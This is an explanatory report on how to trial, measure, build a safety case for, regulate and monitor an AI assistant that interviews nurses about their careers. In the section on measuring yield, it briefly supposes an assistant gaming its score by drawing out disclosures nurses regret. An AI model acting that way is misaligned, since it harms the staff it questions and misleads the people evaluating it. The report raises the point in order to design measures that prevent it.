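Over the eight procedures, the nurses made 88 voice entries and 166 handwritten ones. Voice entries captured 40% to 100% of events before and during a procedure but only 0% to 12% afterwards, when nurses had to confirm instructions with doctors and explain precautions to the patient. The laboratory was a favourable place to test, with one patient at a time and a predictable sequence of events.

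The nurses often stepped away from the patient to speak, which defeated the purpose of recording during care. Some were embarrassed to talk loudly to a device that nobody else could see. One nurse gave a patient a painkiller but did not dictate it, because she thought hearing it said aloud might make the patient anxious. No persona would have included these reactions, because nobody knew about them until nurses tried the device. The percentages are rough because only five nurses took part, but the reasons for their behaviour are convincing.

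### A staged trial of the career interview

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of Hashimoto and colleagues' system in real career interviews. The closest is the group's later test, in which nurses role-played. The design below would move towards a real trial in four stages, so that the worst faults emerge when they can do the least harm.

| Stage | Who is interviewed | Who reads the report |
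|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert review | Simulated nurses | Reviewers |
| 2. Volunteers | About 25 nurses from other hospitals | The nurse and the researchers |
| 3. One ward | Nurses on the ward who agree | The nurse, then her manager |
| 4. Comparison | Nurses on several wards | The nurse, then her manager |

For the expert review, the developers would first change the program to log the remark used to fill each slot, the suspected reason and the question that followed. Two people who know nursing careers would then compare each slot with the transcript and the questionnaire. The simulated nurses should give short, vague and sometimes reluctant answers, as real nurses will.

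The reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the usual statistics can be misleading when faults are rare. Guven and colleagues' two coders gave identical relevance scores 93% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.37 because almost every answer got top marks. Similarly, if two reviewers each flag 5 questions in 100 and 3 of these are the same, they agree on 96 questions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.58. The researchers should report both the percentage agreement and the chance-corrected figure, and have a third person settle the disputed cases.

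In the volunteer stage, nurses would talk about their own careers, some straight after a shift. Only they can judge whether an assumption about them was false or a question was unwelcome. With their consent in advance, the researchers could also plant one harmless false statement in each report and count how many nurses remove it, which would give a first estimate of how well review works. Since no manager reads the reports, this stage cannot test distrust of the employer.

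In a trial on one ward, the manager would now receive the reports but would still interview every nurse in full. Kyoto's handwritten records were a similar backup, because an event missing from the voice notes was still in the official record. The assistant should not carry slots over from one nurse to the next. Nurses who decline to use it could write the report themselves.

Someone outside the nurses' line of management should hold the transcripts, take complaints and have the authority to stop the trial. The researchers should agree beforehand on what would end the trial. Reasonable grounds for stopping would be a nurse in lasting distress, a report that reaches the manager without the nurse's approval, or a question that reveals what a colleague said.

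**Comparison with ordinary interviews.** The last stage needs three groups. One would have only the ordinary interview, another would fill in a written form with the managers' eight headings before the interview, and the third would talk to the assistant before the interview. The written-form group is needed to separate the benefit of the assistant from the benefit of any preparation. Because the assistant can invent a slot and the form cannot, the assistant has to be clearly better than the form to justify the extra risk.

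Trials should assign staff to groups at random. However, if nurses on the same ward are in different groups, a manager who reads the assistant's reports may start asking nurses in every group the same questions. Assigning whole wards avoids this but requires many more wards, because each has its own manager and problems.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
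| Unsupported slots | Questions that rest on a hallucinated slot, per 100 questions | Two reviewers, with the transcript and questionnaire |
| Wrong values | False or misplaced statements per report, before and after the nurse's review | The nurse and a reviewer |
| Information yield | Share of the matters the nurse wanted to raise that reached her manager | The nurse, in confidence |
| Burden | Minutes spent, including on reading the report, and a rating of effort | Program log and the nurse |
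| Distress | The same short question before, just after and a few days after the interview | The nurse |
| Withdrawal | Nurses who decline, stop early or withhold the report, and questions skipped | Program log and researchers |

Slots that never lead to a question need a separate count, because they can still end up in the report.

Yield is harder to measure with real nurses, because nobody has written a list of check items for them. The researchers could ask each nurse afterwards, in confidence, what she had wanted her manager to know and whether it came up. If she lists a transfer request, a training course and a problem with weekend shifts, and only the first two reached her manager, the yield is two out of three. Anything she would rather have kept to herself should not count towards yield, even if the manager found it useful. Otherwise, an assistant could improve its score by getting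 nurses to say things they regret.

The questions about burden and distress should come from a person or a separate form, not from the assistant. Some distress may have nothing to do with the assistant, since talking about leaving a job is hard with anyone. The comparison group will show how much distress an ordinary interview causes.

Results should also cover everyone the hospital invited. Suppose it invites 60 nurses, 45 start the interview, 36 finish, and 32 of those call it acceptable. The approval rate is 89% among those who finished but only 53% among those invited. A hospital that plans to use the assistant with every nurse needs to know why 24 did not start or did not finish, since they did not necessarily all dislike it.

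### How many nurses

Suppose that the reviewers expect about 5 unsupported questions per 100 and want to know the true rate to within 2 either way, with 95% confidence. If every question were independent of the others, they would need

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 457 questions

At ten questions per interview, that means 46 nurses. But questions to the same nurse are not independent. If the model wrongly infers that she dislikes night shifts, it may ask about them three times. The Kyoto trial shows similar clustering. One nurse took part in three of the eight procedures, and her voice entries came to 50%, 47% and 46% of her handwritten ones, while the figures for all the nurses ranged from 38% to 75%. Her three procedures therefore provide much less information than three with different nurses would.

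The standard correction multiplies the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions per nurse and *ρ* is the correlation between questions to the same nurse. *ρ* is 0 if one bad question makes another no more likely, and 1 if each nurse's questions are either all good or all bad.

| *ρ* | Design effect | Questions needed | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
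| 0 | 1 | 457 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 663 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 869 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,280 | 128 |

Nobody knows *ρ* for this system yet, but the volunteers' interviews would give a first estimate. If *ρ* is 0.1, the trial needs 87 completed interviews, which means recruiting about 109 nurses if a fifth withdraw. Doubling the interviews from 10 to 20 questions would reduce the number of completed interviews needed only to 67, and even longer interviews could not reduce it below 46.

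A single ward is too small to measure the rate this precisely. If 30 nurses answer ten questions each, their 300 answers provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones. With an observed rate of 5 per 100, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per 100. The third stage can show whether the assistant fits into the ward's work, but measuring the rate reliably requires several wards.

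Detecting rare harms requires even larger samples. If none of 87 nurses suffers lasting distress, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.4%, or about 34 nurses in a hospital with 1,000. The 3.4% is 3 ÷ 87, a common approximation for the upper 95% limit.

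## Building a safety case for a staff interview assistant

Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power write safety cases to explain why they believe a system is safe enough to use. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the report contains only what the nurse said". The evidence is what someone has observed, for example that two reviewers compared 30 reports with their transcripts and found no invented statements. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, it would need to include grounds for believing that the 30 nurses were typical, that the assistant has not changed since, and that the reviewers would have noticed an invented statement.

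A safety case also covers only a stated use. The use here is a typed career interview, after which the nurse reviews a report and her manager reads it before they meet. The top claim is:

*The assistant asks nothing that presupposes an unsupported fact, and nothing reaches the manager that the nurse did not say and approve.*

The second half is not enough alone, because a nurse may answer a leading question and then approve the answer.

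No test can show that the assistant will never ask an unsupported question, so the hospital has to decide what rate it would accept. The examples below use a rate of fewer than one question in 100. The hospital can set a stricter limit for sending lines the nurse has not approved, because an ordinary program controls what goes to the manager and can block every line the nurse has not selected.

### Six claims and what supports them

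The top claim depends on six narrower ones. The evidence in this table concerns the system that Hashimoto and colleagues published.

| Claim | Control | Evidence so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slots:** each new slot rests on something the nurse said or wrote | The model cites her words and a separate check compares them with the slot | A count of new slots | No rate of hallucinated slots |
| **Questions:** no question presupposes an unsupported fact | A check on the final wording | A few published conversations, some with leading questions | No rate of leading questions |
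| **Recorded values:** each value matches what the nurse said | A quotation beside each value | 85 of 103 values correct | No breakdown of the 18 errors |
| **Review:** the manager receives only lines that the nurse approved | Every line stays out of the report until she selects it | The design includes a review step | No test of whether nurses catch errors |
| **Privacy:** nothing reaches the manager by another route | No hidden scores, no slots carried over, transcripts held outside line management | The manager does not see the conversation | No test of logs or of what omissions reveal |
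| **Stopping:** the nurse can stop at any time, and nothing is then sent without her approval | A stop button and a limit on generated questions | The researchers are considering a way to stop | No working version to test |

The case includes the last two claims because approval means little without them. A nurse cannot edit a separately stored estimate of her intention to leave, and if she stops halfway, she has not approved the unfinished report.

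A hospital could not make a safety case for the published system on this evidence. The first two claims have almost no support, and about one recorded value in six was wrong, which counts against the third. Hashimoto and colleagues do not claim that it could, and they call tests with real nurses essential.

Existing research on language models in nursing gives the hospital little evidence it can use. *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 29 of them, but only one study tested a model designed for multi-turn conversation. A model that answers nursing questions accurately can still make mistakes in an interview, such as asking a nurse about a complaint she never made.

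### Making every slot cite its source

The control for the first two claims works in five steps:

1. The model proposes a slot and attaches the nurse's complete sentence, with its place in the conversation or questionnaire.
2. An ordinary program checks that the sentence is there and that the nurse wrote it. Without the second condition, the model could cite the assistant's own earlier question.
3. A separate model reads the sentence, the question that prompted it and the slot. It decides whether the sentence supports the slot, merely makes it possible, or does neither.
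4. The program accepts a supported slot and discards an unsupported one. If the slot is only possible, the assistant has to ask an open question that does not mention the guess.
5. The separate model checks the final wording for presuppositions before the nurse sees it.

The managers' eight slots need no citation because managers chose to raise them with everyone. Questions about them still go through the fifth step, because a question like "What dissatisfies you most about your job?" is leading even though "job dissatisfaction" is on the list.

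The examples below show how the control should work. The first four slots are for Mori, and the last is for a nurse who has mentioned management.

| Proposed slot | Cited words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strain from night shifts | "I find nights hard" (Mori never wrote this) | The program rejects it at step 2 |
| Strain from night shifts | "My daughter starts school in April, so mornings will be tight" | The separate model should reject it at step 3 |
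| Preferred start time from April | The same sentence | The assistant asks about it |
| Daughter's after-school activities | The same sentence | The assistant asks about it, although the slot is ill-fitting |
| Dissatisfaction with night shifts | "I'm interested in management" | The assistant asks, "What interests you about management?" |

The last question lets the nurse mention night shifts if they are the reason, but it may collect less information than a direct question would. Abduction collected the most information in the simulated test, and nobody knows how much of that gain would remain with this control in place.

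The control needs complete sentences because a fragment can reverse the meaning. If a nurse writes "I wouldn't say I'm unhappy with nights", the words "unhappy with nights" exactly match part of her message.

Even a complete and accurate quotation may not support the inference drawn from it. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' published conversations, the simulated nurse Aoi Endo says that she is taking part in management training. The assistant later asks, "What kind of results or changes have you noticed since taking that training?" Her words show that she is being trained, but not that the training has had any results. She replies that her management skills have improved, although her persona includes no training. Her manager would then read in a faithful report that the training is working. The program would find the quotation and accept the slot, so only the check on the wording could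 catch the problem. A better question would be "How are you finding the training?"

The model can also cite an answer to a leading question, such as Endo's statement that her skills have improved, as support for the next slot. If a question later fails a check, the program should therefore mark the answer to it and refuse to accept that answer as a citation.

The separate model will make mistakes too. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 questions, 50 of them unsupported, and the check wrongly discards 10% of the sound ones. That leaves 855 sound questions. To keep the unsupported share below 1%, the check has to catch at least 42 of the 50 unsupported questions, or 84%. The check will probably do worse if the same model writes and checks the questions. A model that associates management with fewer night shifts may make the same association when it judges the slot.

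Some evidence suggests that separate checks can work. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hippocratic AI system that talks to patients by telephone. More than thirty other models support or check the one that holds the conversation. The company reports a form-filling error rate of 15.0% for the main model alone and 0.5% for the full system. The form check runs both during the call and afterwards, when it can use the whole conversation. A career-interview assistant could run the same kind of check before it shows the nurse her report.

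These are the supplier's own figures, and a patient's form is easier to check than a nurse's motives. Another component can check the scheduling software to confirm that the telephone system booked an appointment, but no database records why a nurse is interested in management.

The checks also did not change the system's error rate in recognising medical speech, which stayed at 7.3%. This matters because Hashimoto is working towards a spoken interviewer. If the speech recogniser turns "I don't mind nights" into "I do mind nights", the model will accurately cite the wrong sentence, and every later check will treat it as the nurse's own words. A spoken version would have to show the nurse the transcribed sentence and let her correct it.

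### What 300 clean questions can prove

Suppose reviewers check 300 questions and find none that is unsupported. The true rate may still be above zero. If each question has a chance *p* of being unsupported and the questions are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* questions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

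With 300 clean questions, the bound is 1%, or 0.99% without the approximation, which supports a claim that the rate is below one in 100. A claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean questions.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1.6% for 300 questions. The reviewers would then need about 474 questions with only that one failure to support a failure rate below 1%. They should fix the number of questions in advance, because stopping as soon as they reach 300 in a row without a failure would select the most favorable stretch of results.

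The formula also assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice 80% of failures, the 300 questions are equivalent to 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because one wrong inference can lead to several bad questions in the same interview. A nurse who gives full answers also leaves the assistant less to guess, so ten good questions to her are weak evidence of how it treats someone who answers in three words.

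The design effect from the trial plan shows how much this matters. The table assumes 300 clean questions, with ten put to each of 30 nurses.

| Correlation within an interview (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent questions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If the test finds no failures, the reviewers cannot estimate *ρ*, because they cannot see whether failures cluster. They could take a value from an earlier trial. It is simpler to pick one question at random from each of 300 interviews, which removes the problem of clustering within interviews but requires ten times as many nurses. If the assistant carries slots over from one nurse to the next, as in the system by Hasegawa and colleagues, even separate interviews are not independent.

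Developers can run thousands of simulated interviews, but if the conversations are similar, they may all miss the same fault. Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2026), in *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, tried to make simulated interviews more varied. They wrote ten personas by hand for an interview about travel and had GPT-4o generate 100 more in each of several conditions. In one condition, half of the personas were long-winded and half were concise. In another, half treated the system as a person, tested it and changed the subject abruptly.

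Varying how much people talked had a large effect on the spread of message lengths, giving a standard deviation of 18.2 words, compared with 7.7 for the handwritten personas. The personas told to test the system hardly changed this figure (7.2). Even the concise group averaged 21 words per message, much longer than a terse reply such as "It's fine, I suppose".

Nakano and colleagues measured how varied the simulated messages were but left fault detection to later work, so they do not show that varied personas expose more faults. It is still reasonable to expect this, and a developer should include such personas when looking for bad questions. However, the 3 ÷ *n* bound from interviews with these personas would apply only to simulated nurses.

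### European rules on AI at work

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI in employment as high-risk. These include systems intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring or evaluating workers. The reason, according to *Recital 57* as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that these systems can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights.

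A career-interview assistant is close to the edge of this category. It makes no decisions, but a manager who has read its report may then decide on a transfer or a training place. Article 6 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task for such an assessment.

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a company system that collects the attendance records employees have entered and sends managers a monthly summary. The exception applies because the system does not score or flag anyone or make recommendations. An assistant that only arranged a nurse's words under the managers' eight headings would be fairly similar. One that guesses at her unspoken reasons is harder to call preparatory, because its guesses influence what the manager hears about.

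The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that profiling has the same meaning as in EU data-protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Hashimoto's plan to estimate nurses' intention to leave would almost certainly count. Abduction might also count, since the model uses a nurse's remarks to infer what she may really want.

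Having a person make the final decision is not enough on its own to exempt an assistant. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement is relevant only as a sign that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. The nurse's review is valuable, but it would not exempt an assistant that profiles her.

A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before launch and register the system. The Commission issued the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation, so the final version may treat borderline cases differently.

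The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A public hospital may therefore have a later deadline than its supplier expects. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would always count as a significant change.

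Other duties apply before that date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data-protection law continues to apply alongside the Act. *Recital 92*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also preserves employers' existing duties to inform or consult workers about new AI systems.

The EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025. The ban, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but holding a career interview in a hospital does not make it medical. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban is narrower than the Act's general definition of emotion recognition and applies only when all of its conditions are met.

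The Commission reads the ban as covering systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice, so a typed interview in which a nurse writes that she feels exhausted is probably outside it. Hashimoto's planned interviewer uses speech and explores "core emotions". It could ask a nurse how she feels and record her answer, but it would probably be illegal in the EU if it judged from her voice that she was upset.

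*AI at Work* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, describes another exception in the Commission's guidelines. An employer may use emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not go to human resources and cannot affect the person's job. CDT criticises this exception because employers could still require workers to take part. A career interview would not qualify, because its purpose is to send a report to the manager.

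A developer could easily break this rule by adapting a product made for patients. Hippocratic AI's system listens for hesitation and signs of distress and adjusts its tone. This may help on a call to a patient, but in a staff interview it could bring the system under the workplace ban.

### England and Japan

England has two standards for managing clinical risk in health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the system into use. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribing tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, NHS England expects suppliers and hospitals to meet these standards. It also calls for a data-protection impact assessment and warns that a product that summarises with generative AI is likely to be a medical device.

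These rules suit an assistant that drafts nursing records or handovers, where an error can affect a patient, but they mostly do not suit one that conducts career interviews. DCB0129 and DCB0160 define harm as harm to a patient, so the hazard log would not include a nurse's loss of a training place because the assistant falsely recorded that she wanted to resign, or her distress at being asked why she is leaving. The scribing guidance covers conversations with patients, and an interview that produces no clinical record is unlikely to involve a medical device.

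A hospital can still use the method. It can keep the same kind of log for harms to staff, make someone responsible for each hazard and require a signed safety case before launch. The person who signs should understand employment and confidentiality as well as clinical risk. UK data-protection law applies to staff information in any case.

Japan has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk employment category. Its AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, sets out general responsibilities and lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but it sets no fines. The government's AI guidelines for businesses are voluntary.

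The Act on the Protection of Personal Information sets most of the binding rules for a career interview in Japan. A hospital has to specify what it will use the information for and make that purpose known. It generally needs consent to collect sensitive information, which includes medical history. An assistant can collect medical history even if it has no slot for it. For example, a nurse who is asked why she is tired may mention treatment for depression. The hospital may also need consent or other safeguards before it sends the conversation to a model provider abroad. The government reviews the Act regularly, so a hospital should check the version in force before launch.

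These duties apply even if the report uses an employee number and the nurse can edit it. The hospital can still identify her, and the law also covers what happens to her words before she edits them.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A safety case describes one version of the assistant. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the team switched off updates during its trial of ambient scribing at several NHS sites so that the product stayed the same throughout. A hospital cannot block updates forever, but it can refuse to let a supplier change the model or prompts without notice. Ma and colleagues' reporting checklist is a useful guide to what to record, including the model's name and version, the prompts and the settings.

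The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, so a hospital that starts earlier will have to write its own.

Without using a transcript, the program can count how many slots the check rejects, how many questions nurses skip and how many lines they correct or leave out. A sudden rise in any of these counts deserves attention. A fall is harder to interpret, since nurses may be correcting fewer lines only because they have stopped reading them. Hashimoto argues for evaluating such systems separately from the viewpoints of nurses, hospitals and designers, since satisfying one group in the short term can harm another in the longer term.

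The manager can also check the report at the start of the career interview by asking the nurse, "Is this what you wanted me to know?" If she says the report includes something she never wrote, the manager should be able to record that error without recording her other answers.

Counting unsupported questions requires transcripts, which independent reviewers could keep for a month if the nurse agrees. Nurses with more to hide may be less likely to agree, so the audit will probably miss some of the most sensitive interviews.

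Reviewers could check one random question from each of 60 interviews a month. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate had risen to 5%. But a single failure is a poor trigger, because reviewers would see at least one in about 45% of months even at an acceptable rate of 1%. They would see two or more in 12% of months at that rate, and in 81% if the rate had reached 5%.

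| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A line reaches the manager without the nurse's approval | Suspend the assistant that day |
| A question reveals what a colleague said, or a nurse suffers lasting distress | Suspend the assistant and investigate |
| Reviewers find two unsupported questions in a monthly audit | Turn off slot generation |
| The separate check stops working | The program turns off slot generation automatically |
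| The supplier changes the model or prompts | Keep the old version until the new one passes the stored simulated interviews and a fresh review |

If the hospital turns off slot generation, it still has the managers' eight slots and can use questions with approved wording for them. The hospitals in Taipei similarly stopped using the model for vital signs but kept it for other parts of the handover. Turning off slot generation is a mild enough response that an occasional false alarm does little harm.

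The hospital should also decide in advance when to withdraw the assistant permanently. Good reasons would be a second unapproved disclosure after an attempted fix, or a trial in which a written form served nurses and managers just as well. Withdrawal should not be difficult, because nurses already fill in the self-assessment questionnaire and managers can go back to basing the interview on it.
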